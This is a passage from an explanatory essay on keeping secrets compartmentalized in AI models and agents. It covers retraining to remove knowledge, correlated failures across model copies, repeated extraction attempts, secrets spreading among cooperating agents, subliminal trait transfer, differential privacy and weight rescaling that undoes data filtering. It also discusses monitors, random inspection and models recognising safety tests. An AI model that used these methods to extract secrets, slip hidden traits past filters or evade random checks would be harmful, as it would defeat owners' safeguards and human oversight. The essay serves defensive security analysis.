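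### Starting again without the knowledge

A developer can return a model to its state before it learned something, which no agency can do with a person. This is easy if the agency fine-tuned its assistant on the GRANITE files and kept a copy of the earlier weights, because it can delete the new version and go back to the old one. It loses whatever else the assistant learned in that round of training, but it doesn't have to find where the weights store the GRANITE information.

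Knowledge from pretraining is harder to take back, because the developer must filter the text and train a new model from random weights. *DatedGPT* (2026) did this for the forecasting problem, training a separate model for each cutoff year on about 100 billion tokens. Investments chosen using the judgements of a version fine-tuned to follow instructions earned 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) when each model had read nothing from the year it was judging. The same test with the latest model, which had read about the outcomes, gave 33.0.

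Retraining from scratch is practical for small models. Training computation grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with 100 times as many weights, trained on 100 times as much text, needs about 10,000 times as much. The developer of a leading model can't retrain it every time somebody names another subject it should not know.

The developer also can't easily confirm that the retraining worked. The filter may have missed some documents, the new model may have inferred part of the subject from the remaining ones, and failing to elicit the knowledge doesn't prove that the model lacks it. The agency at least knows that its analyst remembers GRANITE, and can change its codes or plans if it stops trusting her. The owner of a retrained model may have to take the same precautions without knowing whether they are necessary.

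## What changes when one model runs as many copies?

Need-to-know limits harm partly by keeping numbers down. Anyone on the GRANITE list might sell the reports, lose a laptop or talk too much at dinner, so each extra name adds to the risk. Suppose 100 people hold a secret, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is

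1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

If the owner cuts the list to ten people, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, although nobody has become more trustworthy.

This calculation doesn't apply to copies of a model, because a company can run the same weights in thousands of sessions at once, and every session has whatever training put into those weights. If a developer trained the model on the GRANITE reports, an authorization list would have to name either every copy or none. Only the context can differ between copies, so an owner who wants to compartmentalize information among them has to do it by controlling what each copy's context contains.

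### Counting the people who know

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, published a formula for how the risk of exposure grows with a group. He wanted to test claims such as a faked Moon landing, but the formula applies to any secret that one leak would ruin:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here N is the number of people, p is each person's chance of exposing the secret in a year, and L is the chance of exposure within t years. φ is calculated as it was for 100 people, and the formula treats φ as a yearly rate of leaks. For small groups, L is close to p × N × t.

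Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed. For the internet surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, he assumed that all 30,000 NSA employees had known for six years, which gives a rate of about 4 in a million per person per year. For flawed forensic work at the FBI, with 500 staff over six years, the rate was 60 times higher. Even at the lowest rate, keeping the risk of exposure below 5 per cent limits a group to roughly 12,500 person-years, which is about 2,500 members for five years, 1,250 for ten or 125 for a century.

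The estimates are rough. Counting an agency's whole staff as insiders makes each person look more discreet than they were, while studying only exposed secrets makes them look less discreet. These secrets were also scandals, which give insiders a reason to speak out that shipping reports don't. Grimes concluded that secrets probably last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet, which supports need-to-know rules. But his formula assumes that people leak independently of one another, which may not be true of copies of a model.

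### Copies that fail together

Suppose 100 analysts each guard a different secret, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving it away. On average the agency loses one secret, and it will practically never lose all of them. If the secrets are instead held by 100 copies of one model, each with one secret in its context, a wording that makes one copy reveal its context works on every copy. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of finding such a wording, the average loss is still one secret, but the agency now has a 1 per cent chance of losing all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing none.

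If 100 copies hold the same secret and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of any leak is 63 per cent when they fail independently and 1 per cent when they all fail together. Failing together therefore helps the owner in this case. But agencies create compartments so that one failure can't expose everything, and copies that fail together remove that protection.

Real copies don't behave identically, since their contexts differ and the software usually picks each word partly at random. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much their mistakes have in common. They gave 15 open models 529 questions that people can only estimate, and collected 2.5 million answers. Across the questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 would mean that they always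 rose and fell together. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent answers that 30 copies are worth:

30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.1

Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent. If the copies had erred independently and in random directions, the error would have fallen by 74 to 79 per cent. Discussion reduced the copies' disagreement by 93 per cent but left their shared error unchanged. They first answered alone, then saw each other's answers and revised their own in two further rounds.

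On any single question, however, the copies' answers scattered independently around the model's usual mistake. If a model tends to estimate some quantity a hundred times too high, every copy will tend to do so, but whether a particular copy lands a little above or below that figure is luck. The models were small, and the researchers were studying estimates, not leaks. If leaks follow the same pattern, all copies share a weakness to a given trick, but whether the trick works on a given attempt is a matter of chance.

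Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Two closely related models from Meta did so 97 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges had been independent.

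This matters for the two-person rule, under which two people must approve a sensitive transfer. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of improper transfers. Two independent reviewers would both miss only 1 per cent. But if every copy of a model misses the same 5 per cent, a company that uses copies as reviewers will miss at least 5 per cent, however many it adds. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies this reasoning, which engineers developed for backup systems, to AI reviewers. At a 10 per cent miss rate, adding one reviewer built on a different model works better than adding any number of copies if the copies share more than 1 per cent of misses. That assumes the different model errs independently, which the results of Kim and colleagues make doubtful.

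### Five thousand attempts

If a stranger asks the analyst about GRANITE over drinks, she will probably refuse and report him. The next time he tries, she will be on her guard, and the security officer may have warned her colleagues. A fresh copy of a model has no memory of earlier attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of 5,000 succeeds is

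1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent.

An attacker thus benefits from the same property that lets an auditor repeat a question hundreds of times.

An average success rate of 0.1 per cent can arise in different ways. Each wording might work once in a thousand attempts, in which case the attacker can keep repeating one of them. Or one wording in a thousand might work every time and the others never. Repeating a single wording would then almost certainly fail, but trying 5,000 different ones would be just as likely to succeed as 5,000 attempts in the first case. An attacker who succeeded would also have a wording that works on other copies.

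The copies don't remember each other's sessions, but the owner can log attempts across all of them and block users who keep trying. This works only while the owner runs the model. If the weights are public, an attacker can practise on a private copy, where nobody else sees the attempts. The private copy has the same weaknesses as the target, though it doesn't have the secrets in the target's context.

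### How separate contexts mix again

Separate contexts keep secrets apart only if no text passes between them, and companies often have good reasons to pass it along. They may give copies a shared memory so that one can use another's notes, or split a job among several agents that send each other messages. They also keep logs to find out what went wrong.

Ogundoyin and Ikram measured how far secrets spread in such systems in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (October 2026). They used 485 office tasks from business, finance, healthcare and law, each with a fact that only certain agents were allowed to have. In the main experiment, all the agents ran on one open model, Qwen3-32B. They began with two agents per task, then added others that weren't allowed to have the fact. They monitored seven channels, including messages, shared memory, logs and the files the agents produced.

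With seven agents in a hierarchy and nobody attacking the system, the fact reached at least one of the added agents in 49.9 per cent of tasks. With a simulated adversary inside the system, the figure was 52.2 per cent. The share of tasks with an improper disclosure of any kind stayed between about 61 and 63 per cent. Adding agents therefore spread leaked facts to more agents without making leaks more common.

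The risk depended more on which agents could message each other than on how many there were. Without an adversary, the fact reached an added agent in 45.6 per cent of tasks with four agents that could all message each other, and in 44.7 per cent with ten. With one coordinator and six workers, the figure was 35.3 per cent. The type of message also mattered in longer conversations, where about 26 per cent of turns that asked for confirmation led to a disclosure, compared with under 3 per cent for every other type.

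Ogundoyin and Ikram also checked whether two agents that both lacked the fact could work it out by combining what each had seen. They found no confirmed case in 172,949 pairs. The agents spread secrets by repeating them, as careless colleagues do. That is somewhat reassuring, but the tasks may have contained too few clues. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite other research in which an adversary combined harmless answers from several agents and reconstructed facts that no agent had stated.

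Their remedy is a filter that applies need-to-know to each message. It looks for protected facts and disguises or removes any the recipient may not have. In their tests, this reduced improper disclosure from 96.7 to 29.3 per cent and preserved 94 per cent of the permitted disclosures. Removing every sensitive fact, regardless of recipient, preserved only about 21 per cent. Nearly all the remaining leaks happened because the filter didn't detect the protected fact.

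Training on past conversations mixes contexts more thoroughly. If a developer trains the next version on saved sessions in which copies handled GRANITE, some of the contents may end up in the weights, and so in every copy of that version.

### A fondness for owls

Even if the developer first removes every secret from the saved conversations, something may still pass from the old model to the new one. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, have it continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else. Then they fine-tune a student model, a fresh copy of the same model, on the lists. The student often names the owl as its favourite animal, though its fine-tuning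 data contained only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, adjusting the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves its weights toward the teacher's. The student therefore picks up other traits that distinguish the teacher. In their experiments, these traits did not pass between unrelated models.

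Later researchers found that a teacher model's preference can also pass to a student that is not a copy of it, but much more weakly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small student models on number lists generated by teacher models. When teacher and student were copies of one model, 97 per cent of the students favoured the chosen animal more than any comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two differed in starting weights and training data order, 19 per cent did, typically by less than 1 point.

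The method of training also matters. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named the cat 87 per cent of the time when they trained only a small add-on to the weights, known as a LoRA, but 3 per cent of the time when they adjusted all the weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was a by-product of such add-ons. That conclusion now looks too strong, since Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by adjusting all the weights. But Nief and colleagues showed that the effect can be fragile. One student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, and in 13 per cent without that instruction, compared with 9 per cent before training.

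The models in these experiments passed on a preference rather than a fact. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites work in which a tendency towards harmful behaviour passed in the same way, but none of these studies shows that a codeword or a report could be passed on through a list of numbers. The result matters for need-to-know because copies have a channel that people lack. The analyst wouldn't become fond of owls by reading a colleague's random numbers. A reviewer who checked those numbers for secrets would find nothing to remove.

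Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026, *Phantom Transfer*) extended the effect to ordinary-looking answers to everyday requests, and found that an attitude could pass between models from different companies. They tested 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none reliably stopped the transfer, even those that used full knowledge of how the data was made. They recommend auditing models after training instead of relying on filters alone. Their conclusion that such data can't be filtered may be too pessimistic, because Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found faint traces of the attitude in the data, and that people and AI judges could often spot them.

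### One repair for every copy

Uniformity also makes fixes easier to distribute. A security officer who discovers a new trick for getting secrets out of staff has to warn thousands of people, some of whom will miss the briefing or forget it. A company that finds a way to block a trick can change one set of weights, or one standard instruction, and every copy it runs will have the change from the next session. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw a hint of this when they skipped one stage of processing in a small model. This altered the mistake that all the copies shared and reduced their combined error by about 11 per cent, though they tested only one model on 150 questions. A bad change spreads just as fast, and copies that outsiders have already downloaded don't receive fixes.

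Copies can also start each task with no memory of the last one, whereas no agency could afford to hire a new analyst for every question. Starting fresh prevents information from carrying over only if the owner also keeps each task's documents out of shared memory and future training data.

Keeping secrets in separate contexts can be worthwhile even if the same trick works on every copy of a model. If an owner divides its secrets among 100 copies, an attacker must use the trick 100 times to get them all. If the owner has an independent 2 per cent chance of noticing each use, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. An owner that notices early enough can block the trick on every copy and protect the secrets that the attacker has not yet reached.

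## Are there rules that limit inference instead of access?

Need-to-know rules limit which files someone may open. Computer scientists have also written rules that limit what someone can learn from a system, and some are precise enough for a mathematical proof that a system follows them. Such a rule would suit a model better than an authorization list does, if it covered what the model itself infers.

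### What an uncleared user sees

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined a property called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To test a system for it, take any sequence of commands from its users and delete all those from cleared users. The system passes if, for every possible sequence, an uncleared user would have seen the same output either way:

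output to u after w = output to u after P(w)

Here u is any uncleared user, w is any sequence of commands, and P(w) is that sequence without the cleared users' commands.

This rule is stricter than locking files. Suppose a cleared analyst creates a file about GRANITE. If an uncleared colleague asks for it and the system replies "access denied", the colleague learns that the file exists, so the system fails the test. To pass, it has to reply that there is no such file, as it would have before the analyst created it. The rule therefore covers refusals that reveal information, like the one that gave away Dupont's secret salary.

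A retrieval system could come close to noninterference. If an uncleared user's sessions draw only on a library of open reports, and nobody trains the model on cleared users' sessions, then nothing the cleared users do with GRANITE changes the answers he gets. But the model may still deduce some of GRANITE's contents from the open reports and tell him. This doesn't violate noninterference, because he would have gotten the same answer if no cleared user had ever logged in. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged from the start that their approach does not address unauthorized information that people infer from authorized information.

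The test also misses secrets already in the system at the start, because it deletes only cleared users' later actions. If a developer trained a model on the GRANITE reports before release, every user could ask for the reports' contents without any user interfering with another. The rule is also too strict to be practical. A hospital breaks it by publishing a total based on secret records, because the total depends on those records.

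### One record more or less

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database of totals and averages should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet this goal. Suppose a person's exact height is secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Anyone who knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her height, even if Gross is not in it.

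Dwork proposed a weaker guarantee, differential privacy. The database adds some randomness to its answers so that every answer is nearly as likely with a given person's record as without it:

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

K is the randomised procedure that produces the answer, D and D′ are any two databases that differ by one record, and S is any set of possible answers. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, about 2.7.

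Suppose a clinic has 100 patients with lung cancer, including Mary, and publishes the count with a random error. With the usual kind of error for ε = 1, the published figure is off by 1 on average and has a 6.8 per cent chance of exceeding 102. Without Mary's record, the true count would be 99 and that chance would fall by a factor of 2.7, to 2.5 per cent. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Mary was among the patients could be at most 73 per cent sure of it after seeing the figure, even if they knew every other patient's record.

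Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, used a patient called Mary to explain what differential privacy does not guarantee. A study finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary smokes, so her insurance premiums rise. The study would have revealed this about her health even if she hadn't taken part, because one record barely affects the finding. Dwork does not count this as a breach of privacy. Such findings are the purpose of a medical study, and this one may also persuade Mary to give up smoking.

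The owner of a secret may not be able to take the same view, because the secret may be more like the finding than like Mary's record. For example, the secret might be what persuades a panel of engineers to approve a transit design, which is a pattern across many of the panel's verdicts. Hiding any one verdict hardly changes that pattern.

Google has trained a language model in this way. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes a model with a billion weights whose training protected each stretch of 1,024 tokens, with ε no higher than 2 and a tiny allowance for failure. The model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one stretch, but it can generally supply one that appears in many. A secret supported by weak hints in a hundred documents would therefore get little protection, since no single hint has to contribute much. The protection also reduced the model's usefulness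 to about that of ordinary models from five years earlier.

Google found no memorised text when it tested VaultGemma on passages sampled from across the training data. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead chose passages that appear at least five times in a public collection of text. Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 exactly in 7.6 per cent of cases, compared with 10.9 per cent for an ordinary Google model with twice as many weights. They could not check how often these passages appeared in VaultGemma's training data, but the result is consistent with its privacy guarantee, which weakens with repetition. At ε = 2, one copy of a passage can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 7.4, and five copies by a factor of up to about 22,000.

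### What complete filtering guarantees

Data filtering can go further and reduce a removed document's influence to zero. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) examined in October what this guarantees once anyone can download the weights and train them further. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. If a developer independently draws a sample of safe documents and a sample of harmful ones, then trains only on the safe ones, the mutual information between the weights and the harmful sample is zero, because nothing in that sample affected training.

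The result applies only to the documents the developer removed, and the model may still contain a good deal of information about their subject. Rosati and colleagues point out that safe data can support the harmful task too. Their simplest example is a model with a single weight, a. The input X is either 1 or −1, the model outputs a × X, and the harmful task is to output X itself. When a is 0, the model always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the right answer. But one training step on one example can move a from 0 to 1, after which the model is always right. It learns this fast because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to copy it.

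The amount of information in a model also does not determine how easily it relearns. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b × X. If a is 0 and b is 1, it always outputs 0, and one training step again makes it perfect. If both weights are 0, it also always outputs 0, but ordinary training never changes it, because a small change to either weight has no effect on the output while the other is 0. An attacker could still make the second version trainable by slightly changing one weight by hand.

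Rosati and colleagues then applied the idea to the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Language models contain pairs of weight sets whose effects multiply. Multiplying one set by 8 and dividing the other by 8 leaves the model's answers unchanged but alters how further training affects it. The researchers rescaled some of the models this way, then fine-tuned them on the WMDP biology questions for 293 steps.

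| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 per cent | 60.0 per cent |
| Filtered | 58.5 per cent | 45.3 per cent |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 per cent | 54.0 per cent |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 per cent | 42.7 per cent |

The rescaling takes one pass over the weights and no extra data, so an attacker could easily do it. Rosati and colleagues suggest at one point that filtering may add little or no resistance to relearning. That goes beyond these results, which come from three runs of each model and a far shorter attack than the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues used. The rescaled filtered model also scored lower than the ordinary unfiltered one on questions outside its training set, though the difference is small for so few runs. The results better support Rosati and colleagues'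 more careful conclusion that filtering may slow an attacker down, but a developer cannot prove this just by showing that the information is absent.

Noninterference, differential privacy and complete filtering all limit what the protected data adds to what a reader can learn, but not what the reader can deduce from everything else. If open reports support a conclusion, a reader could deduce it even if the secret file had never existed, so comparing the system with and without the file cannot detect this inference.

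### Limiting what a user believes

Some rules limit inference directly. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2017) describes Angerona, a system that lets an administrator limit how confident a user may become about a secret. Angerona keeps a running estimate of each user's beliefs and blocks any question whose answer could raise the user's confidence to the limit. This is a probabilistic version of the 1979 test that compared what a user knows with what the user must not know.

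One example is a hospital database and a researcher who wants to find out whether a patient called Carl has lung cancer. In a deliberately simple medical model, everyone has a 5 per cent chance of developing it, smoking adds 25 percentage points, and each parent with the disease adds 15. The researcher may see that Carl smokes, which puts his chance at 30 per cent or more. The researcher may also ask about Carl's parents, because they have joined the study. If both have lung cancer, the researcher can work out that Carl's chance is 60 per cent without opening his record.

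If the hospital sets the limit at 50 per cent, Angerona can reveal that one parent has cancer, which leaves Carl just below the limit. It must then refuse to answer about the other parent, whether or not that parent is ill, because refusing only when the parent was ill would reveal the illness.

Angerona limits inference in a way that the other guarantees do not, but its proof depends on a correct description of what each user already believes and how facts are related. The hospital can try to write that description for lung cancer. For an AI model, the description would have to cover everything the model learned in pretraining that might be relevant to Carl's health, and auditors have no reliable way to list that. The model might infer his illness from a prescription or a change of job that the hospital had not thought to include.

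### Showing an agent only what its task needs

Companies that run AI agents mostly rely on simpler rules that do not require estimating anyone's beliefs. The most familiar is least privilege. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and described several levels at which a company can apply it. The company can limit which tools an agent sees, when it may use them, what it may request, how much of the result it receives and what it may delegate to other agents. For example, an agent that summarises invoices might have access only to invoices, with the bank details blanked out, and no way to send email.

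It is hard to decide in advance which permissions a task needs. A user who asks an agent to "triage these tickets" states a goal but doesn't list permissions. A program has to turn the goal into permissions, and a manipulated request may make them too broad.

Even so, the rule addresses the most common failure. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a study of privacy in AI agents, found that when agents leaked information, they most often sent a sensitive fact to someone who was not entitled to it. In a smaller group of cases, the agent removed the fact but left enough context for the recipient to infer it. The structure of a database can also reveal information. For example, a column called "merger partner" would suggest a merger even if every entry were blank. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey, cites attacks that recovered the names of hidden tables and columns by questioning a model that writes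 database queries.

### Judging the combined result

Tallam gives the example of an analyst who asks a team of agents which liabilities could change the value of a company. One agent collects documents from the deal room, where the parties to a sale share their files, and another combines them into a summary. A memo about a possible liability is in a restricted workspace that the first agent cannot open.

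The permitted documents may together reveal the liability in the memo. If they don't, the agents should not present the summary as complete. But if the agents say they had to leave out a restricted source, the analyst will learn that one exists.

Tallam considers the general problem unsolved, partly because a neural network combines the documents in a way that nobody has formally specified. As a partial remedy, a system can record which sources contributed to an answer, forbid certain combinations, or track how each result depends on earlier ones. One system that tracked dependencies raised agents' compliance with written policies from 48 to 93 per cent, a large improvement, but one that covers only the rules somebody thought to write. A library of 1,000 reports contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, too many for any official to review as the US rules on compilations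 require for a single collection.

A company could instead check each finished answer for secrets before the user sees it. The checker would need a list of the secrets, which would make it an insider with access to every compartment. It could also miss a harmful conclusion not on the list.

Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms to see whether any could limit what an agent learns over a whole task. Eight did not limit this at all, and two did only partly. The literature they reviewed contained no mechanism that limits an agent's total use of information to what the original task requires, though one may exist in a private system or an unpublished paper. Without such a mechanism, a rule that judges each search separately would still let agents identify the people in anonymous interviews.

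### Limiting the number of questions

A system can also keep count of what it has disclosed. *PlanTwin* (2026) describes a tool that gives each type of detail a cost and each protected object a budget. It releases a new detail only if

cost of details already released + cost of the new detail ≤ budget.

Suppose revealing a patient's date of birth uses 4 points, a postcode 3 and gender 1, and the budget is 7. An agent can get any two of these facts but not all three. Latanya Sweeney found that the three together usually identify an American. However, someone who already knows the patient's postcode needs only the other two, and the budget allows both. Outside knowledge defeats the budget as it defeated Dalenius's goal. *PlanTwin* presents the budget as a practical rule without a full mathematical guarantee.

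The budget also has to apply from the first question. When Ogundoyin and Ikram followed conversations among agents for up to 20 turns, about 62 per cent of first disclosures came in the first three turns. Ending the conversations after ten turns would have prevented few leaks. But their agents leaked single facts they already had. A budget should help more when an adversary pieces together a secret from many small clues.

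Differential privacy provides a provable privacy budget because the ε values of successive answers add up. Ten answers at ε = 1 can together change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000, the same as five copies of a passage in VaultGemma's training data. Dwork acknowledges that too many accurate answers eventually destroy privacy and that better methods only postpone this. The technique works well for counts and averages, which remain useful with a small random error added, but a legal memo does not. Surapani and colleagues find that such methods do not carry over directly to agents that combine different kinds of documents.

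### When only the key is secret

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, the second of which was that a cipher should not depend on the secrecy of its design. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and they now require a system to stay secure even when an adversary knows everything about it except the key. An army can issue a new key every day more easily than it can replace a cipher machine that thousands of soldiers use.

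A developer who followed this principle would assume that a model knows, or will work out, how its safeguards operate. The safeguards would depend on a few secrets that the model cannot infer because they are random and stored outside its weights and context. For example, a bank can require a digital signature for every payment and keep the signing key on a separate device. A model may know exactly how signatures work and still be unable to produce a valid one, as long as the cryptography is sound.

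Random inspection works in a similar way. Suppose reviewers examine 5 per cent of a model's actions, chosen at random after the model has acted. The model may know everything about the procedure except which actions they will choose. If it misbehaves 100 times, the chance that they examine at least one of those actions is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent, though they still have to recognise the misbehaviour.

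Some checks don't depend on secrecy. A program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof will reject a false proof even if the model that wrote the proof has the program's full code, unless that code has a bug. The engineers who like tidy maps could move toward this kind of check by testing transit designs in a simulation of the trains. Information about their taste would then help the system less, although the system might learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation.

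The principle is much harder to apply when the model needs the dangerous knowledge for its work. Dwork explains that a cipher can hide everything from an eavesdropper because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper does not. In a database, the user and the adversary may be the same person, so no key separates them. Similarly, a model that helps design vaccines needs to understand how viruses infect people, and no key can allow that knowledge to be used for vaccines but not for weapons.

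In such cases, protection has to come from something other than ignorance, such as control over materials. Governments can still guard nuclear material after the design of a bomb is no longer secret. Guarding materials helps less when they are ordinary, and it doesn't help at all when the knowledge itself is the harm, as when an agent works out who gave an anonymous interview.

A safeguard is also fragile if it depends on a secret that the owner can't replace quickly. A company can change a leaked password in a minute, but Anthropic and OpenAI need months to replace weakened cryptography in their systems. A safety test that works only while the model doesn't recognise it may also take months to redesign, and the next model may recognise the new version too.

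Human psychology is the hardest of these to replace. A developer can choose reviewers at random for each design, so that a system cannot prepare for one engineer's preference for tidy maps. But the system can still prepare for the weaknesses that most reviewers share, and the developer has no other kind of human reviewer to use.
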